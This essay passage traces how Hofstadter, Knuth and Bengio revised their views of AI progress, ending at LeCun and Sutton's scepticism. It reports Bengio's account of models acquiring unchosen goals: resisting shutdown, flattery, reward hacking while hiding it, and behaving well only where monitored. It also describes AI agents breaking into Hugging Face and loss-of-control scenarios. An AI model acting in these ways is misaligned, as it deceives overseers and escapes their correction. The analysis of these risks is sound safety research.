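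In May 2014, Hofstadter told about 20 AI engineers at Google that he was "terrified". Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist and his former doctoral student, was in the room, and she opens her book *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* (2019) with the scene. The engineers were baffled, since several of them expected human-level AI within 30 years and looked forward to it. Hofstadter feared that "a superficial set of brute-force algorithms could explain the human spirit", a phrase from the book that Publishers Weekly quotes in its review. He wasn't worried that AI would turn malicious.

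Mitchell took most of her quotations from an interview with Hofstadter after the meeting, so he may have put things more carefully than he did at the meeting itself. Her book appeared three years before ChatGPT, so he was already afraid before chatbots became famous. He had also organised symposia on superintelligent machines in 1999 and 2000.

### What GPT-3 got wrong

Hofstadter remained a critic in public. In June 2022 The Economist published his essay *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, which described absurd questions that he and his colleague David Bender had put to GPT-3. When they asked for the world record for walking across the English Channel, GPT-3 answered 18 hours and 33 minutes. It also answered that the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time in October 2016, and that fried eggs typically have toast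 and fruit for breakfast. Hofstadter called the system "cluelessly clueless" because it had no idea that it had no idea. He inferred that there were no concepts behind its words, only a huge quantity of absorbed text.

That inference went too far. *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* showed that GPT-3 could reject nonsense questions, for instance by answering "Yo be real", if the prompt first gave it permission to do so. A model that can separate absurd questions from sensible ones must hold some information about the difference. Hofstadter and Bender had found that GPT-3 didn't use this information by default, which is a serious fault in something people rely on for facts but doesn't prove that the system is empty. Hofstadter was also looking mainly for faults at the time. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, Aaronson (2022) recalls email debates from that period in which Hofstadter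 was among those more impressed by GPT-3's blunders than by its abilities.

Yet in the same essay, Hofstadter also wrote that he had never expected, or wished, to see such achievements in his lifetime. He said machine consciousness was at least decades away, but asked readers not to hold him to that, because the world was changing faster than he had ever expected.

### The podcast of June 2023

A year later he told Kim that the accelerating progress had "completely caught me off guard". He explained that AI had reached one goal after another that he had thought unreachable: chess, then Go, then translation, then sensible answers to difficult questions, and even poetry.

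When a machine succeeds at a task once thought to require intelligence, it can mean that machines have become more intelligent or that the task needed less intelligence than people thought. After Deep Blue, Hofstadter drew the second, more comfortable conclusion. He had better grounds for alarm in 2023, because by then a single network could translate, answer questions and write verse. In 1979 he had expected that an unbeatable chess program would be a general program, and GPT-4 was much closer to being general than Deep Blue had been.

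His next reason was that when a language model chooses a word, signals pass through its layers only from first to last. In a brain, they also run from later stages to earlier ones, and Hofstadter had thought that deep thinking depended on such loops. He told Kim that it made no sense to him that thinking could come out of a one-way network, and that perhaps he had been naive.

Hofstadter may have conceded too much here. Once the model has chosen a word, it adds the word to the text and runs the network again, so its output becomes part of its next input. GPT-3 picks from about 50,000 words and word pieces, so each round returns at most 16 bits from the last layer to the first, although the network can also use its stored intermediate results for the earlier text. But a thousand-word answer takes at least a thousand rounds, and a person doing a long calculation on paper relies on much the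 same method. The success of language models therefore doesn't show that thinking can happen without feedback. However, this feedback isn't a strange loop, which would also require the system to represent itself.

Hofstadter then applied his old theory of meaning to chatbots. In the mid-1960s he had written a program that filled grammatical patterns with random words. The results were sometimes funny, but he thought the words meant nothing because they didn't track anything in the world. In his view, symbols have meaning when they track real things consistently over a long time. He thought ChatGPT's words mostly do, although he had recently seen it "prove" that every number of the form 3n + 1 is odd (when n is 1, the number is 4). He argued that if the words have meaning, there are ideas behind them, and that ideas imply thinking, which brings some degree of consciousness. He called this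 a slippery slope and said nobody knew how far down it the current systems were.

The first step of the argument is its weak point, since a chatbot's words may match the world only because the people who wrote its training text did the matching. The New York Times columnist David Brooks raised a similar objection in a phone call with Hofstadter, which he recounts in *'Human Beings Are Soon Going to Be Eclipsed'* (2023). Hofstadter replied, roughly, that if a system keeps solving intellectual problems sensibly, people have little ground left for denying that it thinks. He had long defined intelligence as finding the essence of a situation, mostly by analogy. He told Brooks that AI could not do this reliably two years earlier, but was now doing it all the time.

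Hofstadter told Kim that part of him said machines would overtake people in five years, part of him said 20, and part of him had no idea. That forecast is so loose that it would be hard to prove wrong, but he had clearly shortened his estimate from centuries to a few years or decades. He said he thought about the prospect almost constantly and was more depressed than he had been for a very long time. He also mentioned seeing an interview in which Hinton said he partly regretted his life's work, so the two men's alarm that spring was not wholly independent, though Hofstadter had been alarmed for much longer.

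### Machines, minds or both

Hofstadter published essays before and after the podcast that sound far more dismissive. In *Generative AI Should Not Replace Thinking at My University* (2023), published a week before it, he attacked his university for encouraging its staff to draft lectures and emails with chatbots. He wrote that, as far as he could tell, these systems had not understood anything they had ingested in the way an intelligent person would. The contrast with the podcast was so great that one reader wondered whether the recording was fake.

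In July he wrote about a text a reader had sent him, in which GPT-4, posing as Hofstadter, explained why he had written *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He called it "a travesty from top to bottom", according to The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the "nature of truth"* (2023). The book actually grew out of a 32-page letter he wrote in a library in Colorado. Bach came in because he typed the word "fugue" above a dialogue on a whim, and Escher because his father thought the draft needed pictures. *Hofstadter on LLMs* (Mill, 2023) quotes passages in which he says GPT-4's version has "zero authenticity" and calls such models repellent and a threat to humanity, partly because they flood the world with fakery.

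Hofstadter could despise GPT-4's writing, as he did in the essays, and still fear its successors, as he did on the podcast. He had told Kim that the systems of 2023 still made too many mistakes to count as more intelligent than people, and that he was frightened by how soon this might change.

Hofstadter seems to have gone back and forth on machine consciousness. In July 2023 he told Brooks that people were going to have to grant these machines some degree of it. But Gary Marcus later published, in *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?*, a letter from Hofstadter to a reader who believed that a chatbot had become conscious. Hofstadter saw nothing in the chatbot's text that resembled genuine thinking, only glib talk assembled from science fiction. Being an "I", he wrote, means having experiences in the physical world, with suffering, joy and a fear of death. He was judging one excitable kind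 of chatbot prose, and dozens of similar emails had made him cynical about it. Even so, the letter doesn't read like the work of someone who thinks the machines are already well on their way to consciousness.

In June 2025 the science writer John Horgan asked Hofstadter whether ChatGPT still scared him, and Hofstadter said that it did, along with all the rest of today's AI. In Horgan (2025), *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza*, he compares humanity to a driver who enters thick fog and pushes harder on the accelerator. He also recalls an essay from about 1993 on whether intelligent machines would count as humanity's descendants, which he titled "Who will be we, in 2493?" A few years later he changed the year to 2093, and in the interview he wondered about 2033. He told Horgan that he couldn't give a time frame, so these titles are not forecasts, but they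 show how remote the question felt to him. He made the 400-year change by about the end of the 1990s, long before any language model could write a decent paragraph.

Hofstadter changed his mind about machines, mainly about how soon they would match people and how simple a design would be enough. He also told Kim that the human mind was perhaps less mysterious and complex than he had imagined when he wrote his books. His view of what a self is appears to have changed very little. In 1979 he expected machines to gain great ability and a real inner life together. His later statements make the most sense if he now thinks machines could surpass people without having an inner life.

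The telephone call shook Brooks. He had been calling himself a "limitationist", someone who thinks AI will be a wonderful tool but no match for human intelligence, and he had just been cheered by a 2018 essay in which Hofstadter wrote that Google Translate did not even know that words stand for things. After the call he still held his view, but "a lot less fervently". He gave Hofstadter's opinion so much weight because Hofstadter, unlike the technology executives Brooks usually heard from, understood the human mind. Brooks believed that ChatGPT and its rivals had changed Hofstadter's mind in five years. The meeting at Google suggests that the change was slower, and that Hofstadter's private doubts had been growing for decades while his public essays lagged behind.

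One participant in a forum thread, *Douglas Hofstadter has changed his mind about A.I*, was "underwhelmed" and replied that the tools were very good at what they do but were not on their way to being conscious. That doesn't address Hofstadter's main worry, since a machine could surpass people whether or not it is conscious. Elsewhere, readers admired him for admitting a mistake about the subject of his most famous books. Mitchell, who had heard his worries in 2014, remained sceptical of human-level AI.

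### Knuth's twenty questions

Knuth's doubts were more practical. In April 2023 he thought up 20 questions while cycling home and asked a graduate student to put them to ChatGPT. He didn't need the information but wanted to see what form the answers would take. One was a question his father had put to ELIZA, an early chatbot, before visiting Japan in 1968. His father asked when the sun would be directly overhead there, and ELIZA replied, "Why do you ask?" Knuth (2023) posted the 20 questions, ChatGPT's answers and his own comments on his Stanford web page.

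| Knuth's request | What ChatGPT did | The comment on Knuth's page |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chapters in Leon Uris's novel *The Haj* | Gave 51 and an epilogue, in three parts | Almost totally wrong: a prelude and 77 chapters |
| A sentence of five-letter words only | Wrote eight words, five of them with five letters | Better than most people can do |
| An essay without the word "the" | Obeyed in the first paragraph only | "Egregiously and unforgivably" disobeyed after that |
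| Where the sun is overhead in Japan on 4 July | Named Kagoshima, at noon | A correspondent replied that it lies too far north |
| Whether the NASDAQ will rise on Saturday | Gave general advice about investing | The market is closed on Saturdays |

Knuth thought the prose was better than 99% of what people write and called some of the responses astonishing. But it bothered him that the errors were written as confidently as everything else. The answer about *The Haj* contained errors, yet it read like the best of them, and hardly anyone who didn't know the book would have doubted it. He wrote that the topic was too important to ignore completely but "emphatically not for me", and he decided to leave such research to others and spend his time on things that were "authentic and trustworthy".

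Unlike Hofstadter, Knuth had no theory that ruled out capable language models, and his opinion of them began to rise almost at once. In May the physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram gave one of Knuth's programming questions to the newer GPT-4, and Knuth judged its answer the best possible.

### Claude's Cycles

On 28 February 2026 Knuth, then 88, wrote a short paper, *Claude's Cycles* (Knuth 2026), that begins "Shock! Shock!" He had learned the day before that Claude Opus 4.6, a model Anthropic had released three weeks earlier, had solved a problem he had been working on for several weeks. The paper is a written note, so no interviewer pressed him about timelines or dangers.

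The problem came up in Knuth's work on a future volume of *The Art of Computer Programming*. It concerns a cube-shaped grid with m points along each side, where three numbers i, j and k, each from 0 to m − 1, give a point's position. Three one-way roads leave every point, and each raises a different one of these numbers by 1, or returns it to 0 if it is already m − 1. A Hamiltonian cycle is a round trip that visits every point exactly once. Knuth wanted a general rule for dividing the roads among three such cycles so that each road is used exactly once.

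For m = 3 there are 27 points and 81 roads. The three roads at each point can be assigned to the three trips in six ways, so there are 6 to the power 27 possible arrangements, or about a thousand billion billion. *Notes on Knuth's Hamiltonian Cycles Paper* (vaibhawvipul, 2026) explains that a good one is hard to pick because choices that look fine at every point can still produce a trip that closes too early and misses most of the grid. Knuth had solved the case m = 3 himself, and his friend Filip Stappers had found solutions by computer for every m from 4 to 16, but neither had a rule that covered all sizes.

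Stappers gave Claude the problem in Knuth's words and told it to record its progress after every experiment. Claude tried simple formulas, which failed, and then an exhaustive search, which was too slow. At attempt 15 it sorted the points into layers by s, the remainder when i + j + k is divided by m. Every road raises the sum by 1, so it leads to the next layer. Claude also used simulated annealing, which improves a random arrangement through many small changes. This produced solutions for individual grids but no pattern, and after attempt 25 Claude wrote that it needed "pure math". Attempt 27 nearly worked, but Claude couldn't remove the remaining conflicts. At attempt 30 it went back to a solution found by simulated annealing and noticed that the choice in each layer depended on only one of the coordinates. At attempt 31, about an hour after the session began, it turned this into a general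 program.

The rule for the first of the three trips is short:

- When s = 0, raise i if j = m − 1, and otherwise raise k.
- When s is between 0 and m − 1, raise k if i = m − 1, and otherwise raise j.
- When s = m − 1, raise k if i = 0, and otherwise raise j.

On the smallest grid, the trip can start at 022 and run through 002, 000, 001, 011, 012, 010, 020 and 021, which covers all nine points whose first number is 0. It then steps to 121 and continues through the points whose first number is 1.

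Claude had checked its program for m = 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, and Stappers ran it for every odd m up to 101. Tests can't cover all odd numbers, so Knuth proved that the rule always works. His proof for the first trip uses the pattern in the example. The first number, i, changes only when s = 0 and j = m − 1, so it's enough to show that the trip covers all the points with one value of i before moving to the next. Among the points with i = 0, k goes up by 2 each time the trip returns to the layer s = 0. Steps of 2 around a circle of m values reach every value before repeating if m is odd, but they miss half the values if m is even, so the rule fails for even m.

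Knuth then showed that exactly 760 rules of this general type work for all odd m. Claude had found one of them, so its search had many possible solutions. A reader soon published a simpler rule in *An Alternative Hamiltonian Decomposition of the Three-Dimensional Torus Digraph*. By 4 March Kim Morrison had translated Knuth's proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

Even values of m were harder. Claude found solutions for 4, 6 and 8 but no general rule, and when Stappers asked it to continue, it got stuck and eventually could no longer run its own programs properly. Knuth listed the even case as open on 2 March and reported it settled four days later. Ho Boon Suan, a friend in Singapore, had used OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex to get a program for even m from 8 upwards. GPT-5.4 Pro had then written a 14-page proof, which Ho did not have to edit and Knuth found "apparently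 flawless". This result is better evidence of AI's abilities at the time than the one that had shocked Knuth, because the model also supplied the proof.

Knuth wrote that he would have to "revise my opinions about 'generative AI' one of these days". He didn't say which opinions or what would replace them, but he called the result a dramatic advance in automatic deduction and creative problem solving. That description is hard to reconcile with the view that language models only produce fluent imitations of reasoning.

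Knuth's two experiments are difficult to compare as a measure of pace. In 2023 a chatbot had to answer trivia and word puzzles from memory. In 2026 a model could write and run programs to test candidate solutions immediately, and a human helper restarted it after errors and kept reminding it to take notes. Knuth also wrote the note because the attempt had succeeded. Hofstadter's experience offers a closer comparison. In June 2023 friends had sent him two ChatGPT "proofs" of Fermat's Last Theorem with middle-school-level mistakes. Less than three years later a model wrote a new proof that satisfied Knuth. That is a very large change within one kind of work, though one where a machine can check many of its own results.

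### Fear and pleasure

Programmers passed Knuth's opening lines around within days; the developer Willison (2026) posted them on 3 March. vaibhawvipul was most impressed that Claude had restated the problem several times, each time using real mathematics. Kadin2048 (2026), posting on social media, thought Claude's part seemed "pretty mechanistic". Both descriptions fit the record. Most of the 31 attempts were runs of a program, but a pattern Claude spotted in an old result led to the solution. Google DeepMind added the problem to its collection of formally stated conjectures. The entry credits Claude for the odd case and still lists the even case as open, which is out of date. One reader was struck less by the mathematics than by Knuth taking the time to write about it.

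Knuth was pleased and Hofstadter felt dread because they had different things at stake, so their reactions are weak evidence of which of them thought AI was moving faster. Hofstadter had told Mitchell that if a small chip could trivialise minds like Chopin's or Bach's, it would destroy his sense of what humanity is about. Knuth had a conjecture that he hoped was true, and Claude's answer confirmed it for odd m, left him an enjoyable proof to write and gave him material for his book.

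Knuth was also discussing a single theorem, whereas Kim had asked Hofstadter about the future of the human race. Knuth's silence on the dangers of AI in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that he sees none. In 2023 he had praised a column by Marcus for describing the "terrifying consequences" of chatbots, and remarked that novelists had overlooked the stage before superintelligence, when millions of people would have nearly free access to machines that were perhaps 0.01% intelligent. He ended the 2026 note by asking readers not to send him more thoughts on the subject, because he had to get back to his book.

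## Yoshua Bengio: how a shorter timeline changed his research

Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, had worked on neural networks since 1986 when the speed of AI progress led him to change the subject of his research. He shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun and is the most cited living scientist in any field. He gives vaguer timelines than Hinton does, but has based more decisions on them.

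### The turn of 2023

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures. He took the ones he found as signs that the system was still far from deliberate reasoning, which he had been trying to build into neural networks for almost a decade. In his August 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he recalls that within a month or two its command of language impressed him more than its mistakes did. GPT-4 then reasoned visibly better, although he thought OpenAI had probably changed little except the amount of computing power, training and data.

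That unsettled him because he had argued in his own papers that such systems lacked some of the ingredients of reasoning. Another reason, which outsiders couldn't check, was that he had been working for more than two years on a new training method that he hoped would close the gap. He cut his estimate for human-level AI from "decades to centuries" to between five and 20 years (2028 to 2043), with 90% confidence.

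Hinton had given the same range three months earlier, "but without much confidence". The two estimates are not independent, since Bengio cites a talk by Hinton for the argument that digital systems can pool what they learn. Bengio's 90% confidence was high for someone who had just abandoned a much longer estimate. He was right that reasoning could improve quickly, though companies achieved this mainly by rewarding models for solving problems with checkable answers, rather than by using his method.

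In spring 2023 Bengio signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4. He explained in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* that there had been an "unexpected acceleration" and that he probably wouldn't have signed a year earlier. At that point he was mostly afraid of what people would do with AI. He wrote that it would be technically wrong to claim that GPT-4 would become autonomous, and he gave less weight to distant risks because they were uncertain.

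By July he was also warning of AI that escapes human control. He had been reading AI safety research and had concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he told a US Senate subcommittee that loss of control could become possible in as little as a few years. A timeline of under five years worried him most, because scientists, regulators and international organisations would probably need longer than that to prepare.

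### A predictor without goals

In an April 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio proposed a technical remedy (Bengio, 2025). In June he launched LawZero, a non-profit research organisation, with $30 million in funding (Fortune, 2025).

The proposal responds to a problem Bengio sees in how companies train their models. They first train a model to imitate writing by humans, who have goals and want to stay alive. They then reward the model for results, such as completing a task or pleasing the people who rate its answers. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, published in September 2026, Bengio argues that both stages can leave a model with goals that nobody chose. For instance, staying in operation helps with almost any goal, and raters who reward agreeable answers encourage flattery. In CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer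 Yoshua Bengio says*, he gives the analogy of drivers who are rewarded for arriving early and checked only by a row of speed detectors. They will learn to slow down just where the detectors are.

An agent needs intelligence, goals and some means of acting on the world. LawZero wants to build Scientist AI, a system that is highly intelligent but has no goals of its own and few ways to act. Its core is a predictor, which takes a statement in ordinary language and returns the probability that it is true.

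The training data would be roughly what companies use now, but in a different form. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains that direct measurements, program outputs and proven theorems go in as facts. All other text goes in as a record that somebody said something, with details of who, where and when. The predictor has to explain these records by estimating how likely various unobserved facts are. If many people write that the Earth is flat, it must compare the possibility that they are right with the possibility that they share a false belief, which fits the rest of the data far better.

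Politics and psychology supply almost no verified facts. Bengio expects the predictor to learn the format of a factual statement from mathematics and science, then use it to answer questions on other subjects. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him in April 2026 for a podcast by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, could imagine this working well or "completely falling apart". Bengio replied that the predictor would fail by being too unsure, which is safer than being confidently wrong. Experiments are needed to test whether it would fail that way.

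LawZero also rules out any training signal that depends on what happens after the predictor answers. A footballer who wants to be right about his next match can predict a defeat and then lose on purpose. If engineers score a predictor only against a fixed set of past data, it has no such incentive to steer events.

The first practical use would be as a guardrail, a filter on what an AI system says or does. Before releasing an answer, the system would ask the predictor how much the release adds to the risk:

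added risk = P(harm if released) − P(harm if withheld)

The system withholds an answer if the added risk is above a threshold that people have chosen. LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, but it also estimates a 30% chance that telling the user this would lead to harm, so the system withholds the answer. The same check could block harmful actions by another company's agent.

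In July 2026 the organisation published a mathematical argument for the predictor's safety. To do serious harm, the predictor would have to coordinate dishonest answers across many questions, but its training penalises inaccurate probabilities. Under certain conditions, training is therefore extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. LawZero acknowledges in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that the argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes, or larger agents built on top of the predictor. Companies are racing to build agents, so the result leaves out the hardest part of the problem.

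### More hope and less time

Work on this design made Bengio more optimistic. He told Goldman (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix for AI's biggest*, that he had felt "desperate" three years earlier because he had no idea how to solve the problem, but that his optimism had since risen "by a big margin". He also said he had expected agents to improve, and that they had done so exponentially.

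Also in January 2026, he told the World Economic Forum's podcast in Davos that most governments underestimated how different AI would be if the trend continued, and that the risks might arrive "much faster than we anticipate". A few weeks later, the International AI Safety Report, which he chairs, came out. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio: 'The ball is in policymakers' hands'*, he said that AI was still advancing much faster than people's ability to manage its risks. Asked whether researchers would solve alignment (making AI pursue what its makers and users intend) before AI transformed society, he answered, "I really don't know".

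In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with striking abilities in cybersecurity, and in July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Bengio told CBS News in November that both events had led him to expect trouble sooner. The table shows this alongside his previous estimates.

| Date | What he was estimating | His answer |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Human-level AI | 5 to 20 years (2028 to 2043), with 90% confidence |
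| October 2025 | Major risks from AI models | 5 to 10 years (2030 to 2035), possibly sooner |
| January 2026 | AI with "really dangerous capabilities" | Years, a decade or two; "agnostic" |
| November 2026 | When things could go wrong | Earlier than he had thought; no date given |

Bengio's hope in January and his alarm in November can both be reasonable. Scientist AI can prevent a disaster only if it works and is ready in time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of its working rose from 20% to 60% over a year while the chance of its being ready fell from 60% to 20%. The chance of success would be 12% at both the start and the end of the year. In October, Bengio wrote in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), an open letter to AI researchers, that he had never been more confident that a path to controllable AI existed, but that LawZero lacked time and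 people. He had already told the podcast in January that having enough time was "another question".

His remark in January that he had expected agents to improve is also consistent with what he said in November, since he could foresee the improvement and still misjudge when it would come. After the Hugging Face break-in he told the AFP news agency that "people like me have been expecting this for a long time", according to The Times of Israel's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio urges public to be aware*. His record partly supports that claim. In July 2023 he had asked senators whether an AI with strong programming skills could be kept from infiltrating other computers, and three years later agents infiltrated another company's computers. But he had been describing superhuman AI, and the agents of July 2026 were well short of that in most respects.

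This difference helps explain why his dates moved. The time left before AI becomes dangerous depends on how fast its abilities grow and how much ability it needs to do serious damage. Mythos is evidence of fast growth. The break-in mainly suggests that AI can do serious damage with less ability, which would bring the date closer even if progress had not sped up. Bengio treats the two together and gave CBS no new date, so nobody can tell how large his revision was or how much of it reflects the pace of progress.

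### Dangerous without being general

The events Bengio predicts in the table also change. In 2023 he was estimating when AI would match people at most intellectual work, and since then he has mostly talked about when it will become dangerous. He explained why at a summit in India in February 2026, just after Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said that AGI was about five to eight years away. Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless': Godfather Of AI* (2026) reports that Bengio thought it had become "meaningless" to wait for AI to reach human level. He called AI's intelligence "jagged", meaning that a system can be excellent at many complex tasks and very bad at some simple ones.

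Bengio wants researchers to track particular skills that could harm society, because a single date for AGI makes less sense if AI abilities improve unevenly. A system may far exceed people at finding flaws in software while still making mistakes that no child would make. By a strict definition, it would not be AGI until its weakest skill reached the human level, and a government that waited until then would have missed the danger. The safety report describes a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Bengio has also pointed to hackers, allegedly backed by the Chinese state, who used Anthropic's coding tool in attacks in late 2025.

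Uneven abilities can also make AI less dangerous. A cyberattack or an attempt to escape human control takes many steps, and an AI that is very bad at one of them may fail altogether. This protects people much less against misuse, because a human criminal can do the steps that the AI can't. Uneven abilities are therefore a good reason to expect dangerous misuse before AGI, but a weaker reason to expect loss of control before then.

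His argument is also harder to prove wrong than a forecast of human-level AI by 2043, because there is no agreed test for "when things could go wrong." To make it testable, he would need to say which skill, at what level, he regards as dangerous.

### Nearer aims, and the fear of arriving too late

Bengio told CBS News that LawZero had shifted its research towards shorter-term goals that could have an effect earlier, because he now expected trouble sooner. One goal was to show that AI can be trained in a way that doesn't lead to reward hacking, in which a model cheats to get its reward and tries to hide it.

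The change was probably less abrupt than it sounds. In January he had already told the World Economic Forum that LawZero was looking for the "minimal pieces" it could release quickly if progress continued at the current rate. In April he described the aim as an "anytime answer", a plan that would offer something useful whenever time ran out and stronger guarantees if there was more time. The plan therefore starts with the guardrail and ends with a complete agent.

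LawZero can test the idea in two ways. It can train small models, with fewer than 10 billion connections, from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size, or it can train a large existing model further with the new objective and data. Further training is much cheaper and gives a far more capable system, but Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the mathematical guarantee applies only to a model trained from scratch. The less time LawZero has, the more it must rely on versions without the guarantee that sets its approach apart. He thinks those versions would probably be fine. "Probably" is an odd standard for someone who says in the same interview that even a 1% chance of catastrophe is unacceptable, although he can fairly answer that an imperfect guardrail is better than none.

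According to Wiblin, LawZero's critics object that the best systems are advancing so quickly, and cost so much to match, that Scientist AI may come too late to matter. LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists by April. Canada and Germany added 300 million Canadian dollars in September, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. But Bengio says a full-scale model would cost billions. In April he also said that the next year or two should go into speeding up the engineering. If METR's time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow about tenfold in one year and a hundredfold in two.

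Bengio says LawZero needn't match the companies. Scientist AI can use the same text, efficiency improvements and kinds of neural network as they do, so he doesn't expect it to take a decade. A guardrail needs less computing power than a general model because it specialises in predicting harm. If the guardrail works, it would allow more time for the rest of the plan, and a successful demonstration could persuade companies or governments to pay for a large model.

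However, Bengio concedes that an agent much smarter than its guardrail could find cases that the guardrail misjudges. He would have the predictor reject questions when its answer is too uncertain, and eventually train the agent and the guardrail together. LawZero can't do this joint training with somebody else's agent, so the early guardrail is likely to be weakest against the most advanced agents, and it will gain less time the faster they improve.

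He also thinks that, with so much at stake, it would be irrational not to try another method when nobody can promise that the companies' methods will work. This is a good argument for funding LawZero, but it doesn't show that LawZero will finish in time. Wiblin raised a related problem about where safety researchers should spend their effort. If patching today's systems could cut the risk of disaster from 50% to 10%, that would reduce the risk four times as much as a perfect method that then removed the last 10%. Bengio replied that people should do both, and that his project would cost a small fraction of what the companies spend.

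Bengio most wants the AI race to slow down. In his October letter he urged people who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies, and in November he called for an end to developing ever more capable systems. His technical plan therefore depends partly on politics, and he told the World Economic Forum he was less optimistic about politics.

### Why he looked away

When CBS News asked how he felt about his past work, Bengio said, "I should have seen some of the most serious risks earlier." He had known about some AI safety research for more than a decade, and one of his students, David Krueger, had pressed him on the subject. In 2019 he read an early copy of a book about controlling AI, *Human Compatible*, by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. He understood its argument but did not change his work in response.

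Bengio has given much the same explanation since 2023. He was working to make AI smarter and wanted to feel good about it. "It's not money", he told Wiblin. Believing that human-level AI was far off made this easier, since it meant people would enjoy the benefits of AI long before it became dangerous. It also gave him a reason not to work on safety yet, because human-level AI would probably be so different from existing systems that nobody could design protections for it. In his October letter he called this "motivated reasoning", meaning that he believed what he needed to believe.

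Bengio says another emotion broke the habit. In January 2023, when his grandson was about a year old, he began to wonder whether the boy would have a life, and a democracy to live in, 20 years later. Hoping for reassurance, he talked to colleagues who thought all would be well, but their arguments didn't convince him.

This confession makes his surprise weaker evidence of how fast AI is advancing. If he once estimated decades to centuries partly because that was comfortable, some of the gap he noticed in 2023 came from his own bias. He may now have the opposite bias, since LawZero's work matters more if the danger is close. He admitted in his 2023 essay that biases probably still affected his thinking. Wiblin objected that each side can dismiss the other's beliefs this way, and said he finds it frustrating when people attribute his own beliefs to science fiction. Bengio agreed that the arguments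 need answering one by one.

### What would remain if progress slowed

As Bengio summarises it, Russell's *Human Compatible* warns that superhuman AI could threaten humanity if it behaves in ways people don't intend and they fail to keep control of it. Russell published the book three years before ChatGPT, so the warning was not a reaction to what ChatGPT could do.

Bengio made this kind of argument to the Senate by comparing an AI's goal to a contract. No contract can list everything that one side wants from the other, so a party can follow its terms and still exploit the gaps. The instructions people give an AI have gaps too, and a more capable system is better at finding them. It may also work out that it can't reach its goal if someone switches it off, and resist. Bengio added that people tend to close loopholes only after something has exploited them, and that with superhuman AI there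 may be few chances to try again.

None of these steps includes a date. The argument requires AI to become very capable at some point, but it would be no stronger or weaker if that took until 2100. Speed also doesn't affect Bengio's claim that current training methods produce unwanted goals and that the resulting misbehaviour gets worse as models become more capable. His fear that a small group could use AI to seize power doesn't depend on speed either, and in April 2026 he thought this was probably more likely than loss of control.

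Because he expects AI to advance quickly, Bengio believes that treaties and safety research are on course to arrive too late, that LawZero must settle for partial results first, and that companies should stop building more capable systems now. If progress slowed sharply, LawZero could train a large model from scratch and keep its guarantee, and governments would have years to negotiate. Someone who thinks AI is moving slowly can therefore reject Bengio's timetable without answering Russell's argument. Bengio accepted much of that argument in 2019 but changed nothing because the danger seemed distant, and by 2023 he expected it while his grandson was still young.

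## Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton: the case that language models are the wrong road

Hinton and Bengio take the recent progress of language models as a sign that AI may match people within years or a couple of decades. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, thinks language models are the wrong way to reach human-level intelligence. So does Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 award with Andrew Barto for their work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards.

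Both men acknowledge the progress. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton called language models "an amazing scientific breakthrough" that was totally unanticipated, but he put the fluent use of language at 20 to 25% of intelligence. In *AI for the Real World*, also from 2026, LeCun told Gamble that current models are useful and have a market, but he said "Absolutely no" to the idea that they will lead to human-level intelligence.

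Both men now run companies that stand to gain if they are right. LeCun's record weakens this reason for suspicion, because he argued the same while he was chief AI scientist at Meta, which was spending heavily on language models.

The strongest version of their case is that a language model starts from what people have already learned about the world and put into words over thousands of years. It can become very good at whatever people have written down, or whatever a computer can check, and still lack the abilities that let people learn about the world in the first place.

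### What a four-year-old has seen

LeCun estimates that a typical large model trains on about 20 trillion tokens of three bytes each, or 60 terabytes of text. Someone reading eight hours a day would need more than 300,000 years to get through it. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the eyes send the brain about two megabytes a second. Those figures give a total of about 115 terabytes, though Kiến Thức's *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh* reports his total as nearly 100. By this count, a four-year-old has taken in more data through the eyes than a leading model gets from a large part of everything people have written. Much of what the child learns, such as how a full cup behaves when it tips, is rarely written down.

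But bytes are a poor measure of information. What we see changes little from one moment to the next, while writers leave out much of what readers can guess. LeCun has answered that redundancy helps, since a system can learn only from data whose parts predict one another. That explains why a machine can learn something from video, but not how much useful knowledge the 100 terabytes hold. Children born blind are harder for him to explain, because they get almost no visual data and still develop full human intelligence. The volume of visual data therefore can't be essential, although touch and movement may be. His argument also applies only to models trained on text alone, and companies already train their models on images as well.

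### Predicting the results of an action

LeCun's main proposal is to give AI a world model, an internal simulation that predicts what an action will lead to. He described it in Seoul on 12 October 2026, in a talk covered by The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026). In symbols,

s′ = f(s, a)

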